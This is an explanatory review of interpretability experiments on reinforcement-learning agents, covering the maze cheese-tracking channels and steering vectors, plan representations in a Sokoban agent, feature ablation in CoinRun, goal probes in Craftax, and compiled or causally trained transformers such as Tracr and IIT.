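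The position of the cheese makes little difference to the effect of replacing random channels, as expected. But most of the effect of replacing the cheese-tracking channels remains when the cheese hasn't moved, and this remaining effect is larger than that of replacing random channels. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have selected channels with an unusually strong influence on the agent's actions in general. They also note that an average over all squares can't distinguish many trivial changes from a few important ones. Both points seem reasonable, and the second is a good reason to prefer the measurement at the decision square, but they ran the random-channel control only for the average.

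### Moving the target by hand

If the network uses channel 55 to locate the cheese, setting a large value at one position in that channel should draw the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Mini and colleagues set one of the channel's 256 activations to +5.5, changing only one activation out of 32,768, and let the network finish its computation. The agent often went to the part of the maze that matched the edited position instead of to the real cheese.

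To measure how well this works, they needed a score that doesn't automatically penalise distant targets. For a target *n* steps away, they multiplied the probabilities of the *n* correct moves and took the *n*th root:

*P* = (π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × π(*a*₂ | *s*₂) × … × π(*a*ₙ | *s*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent makes move *a* on square *s*. If the agent makes the correct move with probability 0.9 at every step, the score is 0.9 however long the path is.

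The researchers removed the cheese from 100 mazes and targeted every open square in turn. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, setting one activation in each to +1.0. The difference compounds with each step. An agent with a constant probability of 0.647 per step would walk straight to a target ten steps away 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% at 0.695. Strengthening the edit to channel 55 didn't close the gap.

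These low figures also show that control over the agent was quite limited. Targets near the route from the start to the top-right corner were much easier to reach than targets far from it. The edit made the agent more likely to go to distant targets, but the agent often failed to reach them, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the 11 channels. They are probably right, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because a single large number only crudely imitates the pattern that real cheese produces in a channel. A cleaner test would be to copy all 11 channels from a maze with cheese on the target square and compare the result with actually moving the cheese. Any remaining shortfall would have to come from the other channels.

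The size of the edit is also a problem. Channel 55 normally has a value of about 0.6 at the cheese, and the researchers chose 5.5 by trying different values on one maze. A value about nine times larger than usual could affect the agent through a normally dormant pathway, a concern *Position* raises about patching. The copying experiments avoid this problem because they use only values that the network itself produces. The case for channel 55 is stronger because the two kinds of experiment agree.

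### The cheese vector

The researchers also steered the agent without choosing any channels. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the agent on the starting square both times, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

cheese vector = *A*(maze with cheese) − *A*(same maze without cheese)

Here *A* stands for all 32,768 activations of the middle layer. They then subtracted this vector from the layer's activations at every step the agent took through the maze.

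On the starting square, subtracting the vector from the activations with cheese leaves exactly the activations without cheese, by definition. On every other square the agent receives a different image, so the same vector might not work, but it usually did. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of a similar size instead made the agent's movements incoherent, so the cheese vector does more than disrupt the network.

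The vector does not seem to measure how strongly the agent is drawn to cheese. If it did, adding it should make the agent seek cheese more, and a vector from one maze should work in any other. But adding the vector had almost no effect, and a vector from one maze worked in another only when the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first.

Grietzer proposed that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one particular place, and that adding it does nothing because the network already represents the cheese there. This would explain both failures. In several mazes, subtracting the vector changed the agent's behaviour in the same way as removing the cheese. In at least one it didn't, so Mini and colleagues regard the explanation as a good approximation but incomplete.

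### The top-right vector

Turner, who supervised the project, then looked for a vector that would affect the agent's other goal. Grietzer had noticed that the agent was more attracted to the top right when it could reach the extreme corner of the maze. Turner therefore opened a path to that corner, ran the network on the mazes with and without the path, and subtracted the activations without the path from those with it.

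Adding this vector at the same layer made the agent more likely to go to the top right. In one maze where the agent normally stopped well short of the corner, it went all the way with the vector added. The vector often worked in mazes other than the one it came from, and adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

Turner reports several failures too. Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the agent avoid the corner, and Turner could not explain why. In small mazes, adding the vector often had little effect. A vector from a small maze sent the agent to the middle of a larger one. In one maze, the agent still behaved fairly sensibly with the vector multiplied by 5 or even 10, but multiplying it by 20 made the agent tend to move down and left, away from the corner.

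Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the corner's priority and that the vector raises it. But the two mazes used to compute the vector differ only in their walls, so the vector might just as well signal an open path at the top right, which an agent that already tends to go that way would follow. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Forecasts and how they turned out

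The team recorded predictions before many of its experiments, which helps guard against explanations invented afterwards. Before trying the top-right vector, Turner had failed to find any vector besides the cheese vector and gave the first idea a 30% chance of working, but it worked.

Turner also predicted, with 80% confidence, that the cheese vector would clearly work on at least 7 of the other 14 maze agents, having deliberately avoided looking at their results. It worked on 12, so the forecast was too pessimistic. The result was ambiguous for the agent trained with a 2×2 region, which rarely goes out of its way for cheese. The agent trained with cheese only in the corner square never does, so there was nothing to remove. The 12 successes are the best evidence that the method works on more than one network, although Turner judged success by looking at plots of the agents' movements.

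The prediction that mattered most to the team's theory did less well. The researchers think of an agent as a collection of separate influences on its behaviour, each active in situations like those where it earned reward. Turner had therefore expected straight-line distance to the cheese to matter even after accounting for the number of steps. The first analysis seemed to confirm this, but straight-line distance had the least secure effect of the three distances. When the team repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 mazes, leaving it out made no difference to accuracy.

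The single edit to channel 55 produced the most striking result. Turner had a hunch that it would work but did not write down a prediction before trying it. Turner did give a 65% chance that similar vectors could quickly change a language model's tendencies, and other researchers later used the technique widely for that purpose.

### Where the wrong direction appears

Channel 55 is in the middle of the network, and the experiments on it don't show how the agent ends up going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. A follow-up project searched for the answer in the last convolutional layer. It compared two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the route to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other. Channel 121's activations, summed over the whole grid, came to about 35 when the route led up and about 10 or less when it led in another direction.

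Channel 121 was then tested on 1,000 mazes like those in training and 1,000 with the cheese outside the usual region. In the training-like mazes, when the sum was above 30, the cheese was almost certainly up from the agent, and the agent went up. In the others, the agent still went up about 95% of the time when the sum was above 30, but the cheese was usually in another direction. The final layers therefore respond to the channel in the same way in both kinds of maze. The error arises earlier, when the network computes a high value for a route that leads to the corner instead of the cheese. Another channel behaved the same way for moves to the right.

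In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, setting channel 121 to zero raised the share in which the agent reached the cheese from 40% to 52%. This shows that the channel pushes the agent upwards. It is weaker evidence that the channel is responsible for the misgeneralisation, because an agent rarely needs to go up to reach the bottom right, so weakening any upward tendency would help it there. Putting the cheese in the top left corner would be a good control. If channel 121 simply means "go up", setting it to zero should make the agent worse at reaching cheese there.

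Trim and Grayston tested a different idea, that the agent might use the corner as a stopping point on the way to the cheese. Their saliency maps estimated how much each part of the image influenced the output. In a maze where the agent was equally far from the cheese and the corner, the area around the cheese had a strong influence, yet the agent moved away from it towards the corner. A saliency map doesn't show whether the cheese attracts or repels the agent. If the corner were a stopping point, an agent already there should turn towards the cheese. Instead, it moved down with a probability of about 51% and left, towards the cheese, with less than 10%. That counts against the idea, though they tried only one maze.

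### A belief about the cheese or a goal of reaching it

When the team first published these results online, a reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation to get cheese, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese changes its location but not how much the agent wants it, so a channel that tracks the cheese's location looks more like a belief. On this view, editing channel 55 is like moving a restaurant's sign across the street, which sends hungry people to the wrong building without changing how hungry they are.

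Much of the evidence suggests that the edits change what the agent registers rather than what it pursues. The cheese vector seems to work by hiding the cheese at one location. The network's structure also supports this interpretation. Each convolutional layer passes information only a short distance across the grid, so by the middle layer, a cheese pixel in the corner of the image can affect only 25 of a channel's 256 activations, and one in the centre can affect about 100. If the agent is far from the cheese, the activation in channel 55 at the cheese's position therefore can't depend on where the agent is. But the agent's choice does depend on its distance from the cheese, so later layers must account for that distance.

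Another researcher's probing experiments are consistent with this. In mazes without walls, linear probes detected whether cheese was present almost perfectly from nearly every layer, even though cheese affected the agent's movements only when it was close. Closer cheese had a larger effect on the activations only in the last third of the convolutional layers.

The researchers replied that motivation must at some level reduce to simpler computations, none of which will look like a motivation on its own. By "cheese-seeking motivation" they mean whatever part of the network draws the agent to a target that moves with the cheese, and channel 55 belongs to that part. Turner similarly takes "wants X" to mean that something steers the policy towards X in certain contexts. The researchers added that edits to channels 42 and 55 have different effects, so each may feed a separate computation that steers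 the agent towards cheese under slightly different conditions.

This definition is coherent, but it does not separate the agent's goals from its beliefs, a distinction that matters for control. Someone who wanted the agent to stop pursuing cheese could use channel 55 only to mislead it about where the cheese is. The reader argued that in a more capable agent with complicated plans, changing a belief would not reliably produce the intended behaviour. The researchers agreed, and said they were mainly interested in how such motivations are built, not in this kind of control.

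An experiment could distinguish the two readings by varying the cheese's value independently of its position. Suppose a new agent earns +10 for reaching the cheese when the floor is brown and −10 when it is blue. If a channel encodes a belief, it should follow the cheese on both floors, and editing it should attract the agent on brown and repel it on blue. If the channel encodes a goal, it should mark the cheese only on brown, and editing it should attract the agent on either floor. Mini and colleagues' agent can't be tested this way because reaching the cheese always earned it a reward.

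Researchers could run a partial test on the existing agent by comparing mazes that have the cheese in the same place, some where the agent goes for it and some where it doesn't. If the 11 channels have the same values in both groups, they represent where the cheese is and not whether the agent will pursue it.

### What the agent's behaviour can confirm

Mini and colleagues' edits changed the agent's behaviour as predicted often enough to show that subtracting activations and editing single channels can partly control a trained agent. Subtracting the cheese vector also partly controlled most of the related agents.

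The claim that 11 channels represent the goal can't be checked against a list of the true ones, because no such list exists. The researchers' edits suggest that a channel can follow the cheese without steering the agent. In one experiment they used only seven of the 11 channels, which they called the effective ones. If the mechanism had been planted, they could have scored their choice of channels and learned whether a 40% effect with an 11% error is typical of a correct hypothesis or of one that is half right.

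Behaviour also gives little evidence of how the network turns the position of the cheese into a route through the walls. Trim and Grayston thought they saw the beginning of a search in the second convolutional layer. Activations related to the mouse seemed to spread along the corridors, with one pattern on the path that starts upwards and another on the path that starts to the right. They described the pattern as fuzzy and did not intervene on it, so the idea that this agent plans its route at all remains a guess.

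## Testing for plans and goals in Sokoban, CoinRun and Craftax agents

Sokoban is a better game for looking for planning than a maze without loops, which an agent can solve without comparing plans because there is only one direct route to each square. In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares, but can't pull them. A box in a corner stays there, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets in an 8×8 area.

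### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Most of the research concerns agents with a recurrent network, which carries activations from one move to the next as memory. The architecture, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), dates from 2019. It has three convolutional layers with 32 channels each, and every channel is a grid that matches the board square for square. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick. The agent receives a reward of +10 for finishing a level, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and −0.1 for every step. The designers gave the network no simulator of the game and no search procedure.

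The agent nevertheless behaves as if it plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues report that making the agent wait six steps before its first move raises its success rate by 4.7% (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). But extra computation might also help an agent that only applies complicated rules of thumb. Bush, Chung and colleagues therefore looked for plans in the activations of a DRC agent they had trained (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

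The researchers guessed that a plan would consist of two labels for each square of the board. One gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other gives the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never. Once the episode is over, the researchers can fill in the true labels from what the agent did and use them as ground truth for the probes.

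Each probe reads the 32 activations at one square in one layer. As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw contents of the square. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could get high accuracy by always predicting it. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high for a label only if the probe finds most of the squares with that label and is usually right when it predicts the label. For box pushes, probes on the second layer scored 0.91–0.93 on each of the four directions. The baseline scored 0.31 on "right" and 0 on the other three.

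A single square is a very weak baseline, so they also gave both kinds of probe a 3×3 patch. The baseline rose to 0.40–0.42 and the probes on activations to 0.93–0.94. The small gain for the probes on activations suggests the network stores the label for each square at that square. The gap between these probes and the baseline shows the network computes something that a linear probe can't get from the nearby squares.

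To watch plans form, the researchers held the agent still for its first five steps and decoded the labels after each of the 15 ticks. The labels matched the agent's later behaviour more closely as the ticks went by. In one level, the decoded plan was at first to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, but this would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from getting behind the box. Over the next few ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that worked.

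In other levels, parts of the route grew forward from a box, backward from a target, or in several places at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at the same time until the two paths meet. These examples were selected, and many come from levels the researchers designed to make the plans easy to see, so they suggest an algorithm more than they establish one.

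### How often an edited plan changes what the agent does

A probe learns a vector for a label such as "up". Bush and colleagues edited the agent's plan by adding such vectors to its activations at chosen squares. They built 400 levels that offered a choice between a short and a long route, 200 for walking to the boxes and 200 for pushing a box. They added the "never" vector at squares on the short route, added the vector for the first move of the long route, and counted the edit as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

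The agent walked the long way in 90–99% of levels, depending on which layer was edited. Editing the first layer made it push the box the long way in 56% of levels, compared with 73% for the second layer and 81% for the third. Random vectors of similar size, added as a control, made the agent walk the long way in about 30% of levels, probably because anything that diverts the agent from the short route leaves it only one alternative. When added to the third layer, random vectors made the agent push the box the long way in 4% of levels.

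The second layer has the more accurate probes for box pushes, but edits to the third layer work better. Accuracy therefore doesn't tell a researcher where an edit will have the most effect. Taufeeque and colleagues found much larger mismatches when they tested several kinds of probe on hard levels from the standard set. They made the smallest change to the activations *h* that would raise the probe's output to a chosen value α:

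*h*′ = *h* + *p* · max(0, α − *p*·*h*) / ‖*p*‖²

where *p* is the probe's direction. For the two direction probes they also set the outputs for the competing labels to zero. They recorded how often the agent then did what the edit called for. A second measure, the best case, tries all the alternatives and counts a success if any of them works.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average success of edits | Best case |
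| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent's steps | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts well, but editing the activations along its direction has almost no effect. The best case matters most for box pushes because many of the requested pushes would have ruined the level, and the agent tended not to make them. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that this may be a malfunction, because they edited only the square under the box and left contradictory information about other squares in the activations.

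The low scores for the agent's own steps are hard to compare with the 90–99% that Bush and colleagues obtained, because the tests were very different. Bush and colleagues edited many squares at once, throughout the episode, in levels with two clear options, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square at a time in ordinary levels. In ordinary levels the agent is often pushing a box, and the plan for the box determines where the agent steps. A success rate for an intervention therefore means little without a description of the levels and of how much the researchers changed.

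An unfinished plan also explains why the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level and returns to where it was, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that it does this to gain time for computation. The decoded plans were worse at the start of these circles than at matched moments elsewhere (F1 of 51% against 68%), and they improved faster during the circles. Making the agent wait six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with a wait of the same length, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

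### Reading the plan from single channels

In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels by hand instead of using probes. They labelled 59 of them as path channels, which represent the plan directly. In a channel for "box moves right", for example, a high activation at a square means that a box on that square will go right. The other 37 channels determine the next action, mark objects or have no clear meaning.

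To test the labels, they erased the value a channel stored from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current observation. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, they also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the success rate by 41.3%. This rules out the number of channels as the explanation for the difference.

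Editing the channels directly also worked better than editing along the probes' directions. The success rate for the agent's own steps was 53.2%, compared with 20.7% at best for the probe. The difference was small for box pushes, 86.3% against 82.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan, as well as to the path channels. Training a probe doesn't discourage this, because the correlated channels improve its predictions.

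Once they knew what the channels meant, the researchers could read part of the planning procedure from the weights between them:

1. Filters that respond to the image start short pieces of path next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Other filters extend each piece by a square or so at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Extending straight ahead has larger weights than turning.
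3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same filters carry these back along a path that runs into an obstacle, which erases it.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

They checked some of these steps by changing the weights. In a level with two equally good routes, one route normally suppresses the other within a few steps. When they set the connections between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. Strengthening the extending filters by a factor of 1.4 let the agent solve a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards (the 8×8 area and its walls). They also found the extending filters and the competition between directions in four other networks they trained independently.

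Whether this procedure counts as search is debatable. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, predicting the outcome of each and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not do this, partly because they found no representation of a plan's value. The later work found competing routes and a mechanism that selects between them. But the strength of a route does not reflect its length, even though each step reduces the reward. The agent usually selects shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. The agent therefore selects among plans using a criterion that only roughly matches the training objective.

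These experiments provide more evidence about the agent's plans than about its goal. Every Sokoban level has the same goal, so researchers can't compare the network's activations under different goals.

### Blinding a CoinRun agent

Editing weights is a different kind of test because the change is permanent and the researcher can see what the agent can no longer do. In 2020 a team tried this on an agent that played an early version of CoinRun, in which the coin is always at the end of the level. Besides choosing actions, the agent's network outputs a value, roughly its estimate of the probability of finishing the level.

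The team first asked which activations in a middle layer raise or lower this value. If *F*(*a*) is the value that the rest of the network computes from the layer's activations *a*, each activation *a*ᵢ gets the credit

*a*ᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*/∂*a*ᵢ(α*a*) dα

and the credits add up to *F*(*a*) − *F*(0). They then applied non-negative matrix factorisation, the method that had found so little in the microprocessor, to these credits instead of to the activations. It returned a few directions, which the team named after the images that activated them most, such as "buzzsaw", "coin" and "enemy moving left".

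If the names are right, removing the buzzsaw direction should make the agent run into buzzsaws without affecting its other skills. To remove a direction *v*, the team changed the weights of the next layer so that it received *x* − (*v*·*x*/‖*v*‖²)*v* instead of each activation vector *x*. They ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded the cause of each failure.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
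| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Failures rose almost entirely in the columns that matched the names, whereas an edit that simply damaged the network would have raised failures in every column. The third agent also ran into more enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can turn round.

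The team controlled the game, so they could also measure how complete the blindness was by making buzzsaws invisible. The original agent then failed 32.20% of levels because of buzzsaws. This gave the team a clear upper limit for the edit's effect, which few interpretability experiments have. The edit produced only about 39% of the increase that real blindness would cause, so the network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws.

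This tests only what the agent perceives. The coin direction usually raised the value, but that doesn't show that the agent pursues coins, because a coin and a long wall appear together at the end of every level. The team points out that a network could add 1% to the value for each of them, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same result. The critic of Langosco and colleagues' agent responded to the end of the level and ignored the coin. Removing the coin direction and testing this agent on levels with the coin somewhere else would help to show whether it pursues the coin.

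### The diversity hypothesis

The team could name directions in only one layer, the one that seemed to recognise objects. CoinRun's levels vary in how objects are arranged, but not much in how the objects look or in the rules of the game. The team therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis: a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, its training data are diverse enough at that level. They reason that a network trained on data with little variety can memorise it, using features that will mean little to a person.

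They tested this by training agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers then rated how interpretable eight features of each agent were. Their ratings averaged 20% for agents trained on 100 levels, 14% for 1,000, 68% for 10,000 and 84% for 100,000. Over the same range, the share of new levels that the agents completed rose from 63% to 99%.

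The trend is large, but the ratings are noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. Diversity and generalisation rose together, so the experiment doesn't separate them. The team considered the hypothesis highly unproven.

Later evidence is indirect. Filan (2024, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*) trained networks to predict CoinRun's reward. The networks had low error on test data from the same game, but they did not adequately represent the relevant features and predicted reward badly in unfamiliar situations. So a varied game doesn't guarantee interpretable features. This is not quite a counterexample, because the hypothesis concerns features the task requires, and predicting reward may require fewer than playing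 does. In image recognition, a comparison of nine networks found that larger training sets did not make the networks easier for people to interpret, although a larger set is not necessarily more diverse in the relevant way.

### Trying to redirect a Craftax agent

Craftax is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. It earns reward for a long list of achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. For example, it needs wood to make a crafting table, and a crafting table to make a pickaxe. An agent that reasons about goals might therefore track which achievement it is working towards. In 2025 a researcher looked for a representation of the current goal in a transformer agent with about 5 million parameters, hoping to redirect the agent by changing it.

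Linear probes predicted the agent's next achievement with high accuracy. They also predicted the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft and the next square it would interact with. But probes on the raw observation were just as accurate, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what to do next. Steering the agent with the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals.

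The researcher concluded that the agent doesn't seem to represent explicit goals. The failed steering supports this, but the probes support it only weakly. When the observation reveals the next achievement, a probe will succeed whether or not the network represents a goal. Testing for a goal requires situations that look the same but lead to different choices, much as a maze test has to place the cheese away from the corner. Craftax might provide some, because it rewards each achievement only the first time. Two episodes could reach the same surroundings and inventory after different achievements, so the next goal might differ.

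The researcher had more success with weights. They trained the agent further on a new reward, such as one given only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights, and then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Across 12 such rewards, copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new task as the retrained one.

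Repeated training on the same reward changed many of the same weights each time, and training to hunt zombies changed many of the same weights as training to hunt skeletons. When the researcher copied the weights for two tasks at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

The researcher thinks the changes to these weights are more likely to have strengthened reflexes than to have altered a stored goal. If the agent had a general planning mechanism that used a stored goal, changing the few weights that store it would redirect the agent. But if the agent has only a large set of reflexes, such as mining coal whenever coal is near, further training could strengthen the ones that earn the new reward. This might also change few weights, affect similar weights for similar tasks and allow two tasks to combine.

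The choice of tasks makes the result harder to interpret, because in every case the copied weights may have increased a tendency that was already there. Ten of the 12 rewards were for things that already earned the agent a reward the first time it did them, and the other two were for placing stone on water or on lava, which helps it get around. Each new goal also took 50 million steps of training, whereas Mini and colleagues set a goal by hand by changing one number in a maze agent. A stronger test would be to learn from 11 of the tasks how the weights encode a goal, and then edit the weights to add the twelfth goal without training on it.

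### Predicting which inputs will fool a network

Researchers can also test a claim about a network's internals without changing the network, by using the claim to predict an input that will fool it. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (Bloom and Bailey, 2023) did this with a small transformer trained to imitate recorded episodes of a memory game. The player starts next to a key or a ball, which serves as the instruction, then walks down a corridor and must turn towards the matching object. On the best route, the player sees the instruction only at the start, so the network has to retrieve it from an earlier observation.

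The network represents an observation as a sum of vectors, one for each object or colour at each position. Bloom and Bailey found a direction among these vectors that separates "the instruction is a key" from "the instruction is a ball". Some objects in irrelevant positions also had vectors that pointed along this direction, so the researchers predicted that adding the right ones to the scene would make the network respond as if the instruction had been swapped. Adding them was as effective as swapping the instruction itself, and changing the activations along the direction had the same effect.

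The same distractors fooled a second network trained on the same data, so the weakness probably comes from the task and the data rather than from one training run. A merely plausible explanation would be unlikely to predict which object in which place would cause the error. But this network was an easy case because its designers had built the observation as a simple sum, which made the effect of adding an object easy to calculate.

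### Baselines and causal tests

The Craftax and Sokoban probes both had high scores, and only comparison with a probe trained on the input showed which scores were evidence that the network had computed something. Researchers should report this baseline whenever they use a probe to argue that a network has computed a plan or a goal. The baseline should have access to everything the network could have used, including earlier observations if the agent has a memory and distant squares if the task is a board game. A baseline with too little of this information will make information that was already in the input look like the result of planning.

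To test whether training produced the representation, researchers can run an untrained copy of the network on the same observations and fit the same probe to its activations, using the trained agent's behaviour as the labels. An input-only baseline can't test this because even a recurrent convolutional network with random weights mixes information from different squares and moments, which may make that information easier for a probe to use. Bush and colleagues used random probe directions as a control for their edits, but this control tests whether the choice of direction matters.

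Studies that use sparse autoencoders to interpret language models also need an untrained network for comparison. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on trained and randomly initialised language models of many sizes. In many settings, common measures of autoencoder quality did not distinguish the autoencoders for trained models from those for random ones.

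A claim that an agent uses a plan also needs evidence that the plan affects its behavior. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied an agent that forages for food in ForageWorld, a large world built on Craftax. A decoder could accurately predict the agent's position at least 50–100 steps ahead from the network's memory. They call this a strong indicator of planning. The Sokoban probes could also predict most box pushes 50 steps ahead, but in that work the researchers also changed the pushes by editing the plan.

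The foraging agent regularly returns to places where it has found food, so its future position could be predictable from its current position and habits even if it chose each step without planning ahead. Its training also included an extra objective to track its position, which would make its current position easy to decode. If the network holds a plan, changing the part that encodes a later destination should send the agent somewhere else.

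The effect should also be one that rival explanations don't predict. Random vectors sent the Sokoban agent the long way round in about 30% of the walking levels, so a 30% success rate there would have been no evidence of a plan. The copied Craftax weights had a large effect, but either a planner or a set of reflexes could have produced it. The CoinRun edit was more informative because the team had predicted which hazard would make the agent fail, and the failures from other hazards showed what general damage would have looked like.

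## Building a network that contains a chosen mechanism

Nobody chose the internal mechanisms of the maze, Sokoban and CoinRun agents, so researchers could only test an explanation by checking its predictions. They can compare an explanation with the true mechanism if they compile a chosen program directly into a network's weights, or train a network until its internal steps match those of the program.

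### Compiling a program into weights

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Each variable holds one value per token. An elementwise operation changes each value independently, as a multilayer perceptron (MLP) does. To move information between positions, a program uses `select`, which marks which positions each position reads from, and `aggregate`, which averages the values there. Together, they act as an attention head.

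Some familiar tasks are awkward to write in RASP because it processes all positions in parallel. A sorting program, for example, can't swap neighbours one pair at a time. *TracrBench* (2024), a collection of RASP programs, includes a sorting program that counts, for each number, how many others are smaller and moves the number to that position.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present a compiler for RASP. Their main example is a program that computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

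1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` gives 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages `is_x` over the marked positions.

| Token | x | a | c | x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Values averaged | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

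Tracr first builds a graph of the dependencies between variables and computes the values each variable can take. It turns each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head, then assigns them to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Finally, it reserves part of the residual stream (the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to) for each variable and sets the weights.

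For this program the vector has 14 entries. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The MLP looks up the token and writes 1 or 0 into the `is_x` entry. The attention head gives each pair of positions a score *S*ᵢⱼ, which is 1 if the program marks position *j* for position *i* and 0 otherwise. It converts the scores into weights:

*A*ᵢⱼ = exp(100 *S*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(100 *S*ᵢₖ)

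The factor of 100 gives each of the *n* marked positions a weight of almost exactly 1/*n* and the other positions almost none. At the third token, the head therefore averages 1, 0 and 0, and writes 1/3 into the `frac_prevs` entry.

### What makes compiled networks unusual

Most of a compiled network's weights are zero. It also keeps a separate vector entry for each variable through all the layers, even if only one layer uses it, whereas variables in a trained network seem to share directions. RASP also can't express some things that language models do, such as making several possible next words slightly more likely. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for interpretability methods.

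One attempt to make the compiled networks more realistic squeezed their internal vector into fewer dimensions. The compiled weights stayed frozen, and only a matrix that maps the vector to a smaller one was trained. The loss rewarded correct answers and layer outputs that matched those before compression. The running-fraction network still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14.

Compressing a sorting network changed its mechanism. The network still sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original ones stayed around 0.8 (1 would mean they point the same way). The compiled network has a separate entry for each position a number could move to, whereas the compressed network seems to store the position as a single number. The compiler's labels therefore no longer exactly described the compressed network.

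*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that when Tracr networks were compressed, their performance collapsed before they stored more features than they had dimensions, by the paper's measure. Features can share dimensions well only if most of them are inactive on most inputs, and the variables in these small programs are active too often. So a researcher who compresses a Tracr network can lose the ground truth without making the network much more realistic.

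### Training a network to match a program

Interchange intervention training (IIT) starts from an ordinary network. The designer assigns each variable in a program to a part of the network, such as an attention head. Training then adjusts the weights until swapping that part's activations has the same effect as swapping the variable's value in the program.

Suppose a program computes *f*(*x*) = 3*x* + 2 by first calculating *v* = 3*x* and then adding 2. On the base input *x* = 1, the program outputs 5. On the source input *x* = 4, *v* is 12. If *v* takes its source value during the base run, the program outputs 12 + 2 = 14. Likewise, when the network runs on 1 with the activations for *v* that it computes on 4, its output should change from 5 to 14. If the output only changes to 10, that part of the network doesn't carry all of 3*x*, and training reduces the gap between 10 and 14.

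Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define the loss as

*L*(IIT) = Σ Loss( *I*(*H*, *b*, *s*, *V*), *I*(*N*, *b*, *s*, Π(*V*)) ), summed over pairs of inputs *b* and *s*

*H* is the program, *N* the network, *V* a variable in the program and Π(*V*) the part of the network assigned to it. *I*(*M*, *b*, *s*, *V*) is the output of *M* on the base input *b* when *V* is set to the value it would have on the source input *s*. Loss measures the difference between the program's output and the network's, for example as a squared difference. If the total loss over all pairs of base and source inputs is zero, every such swap has the same effect on the network as on the program. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the program give the same answer.

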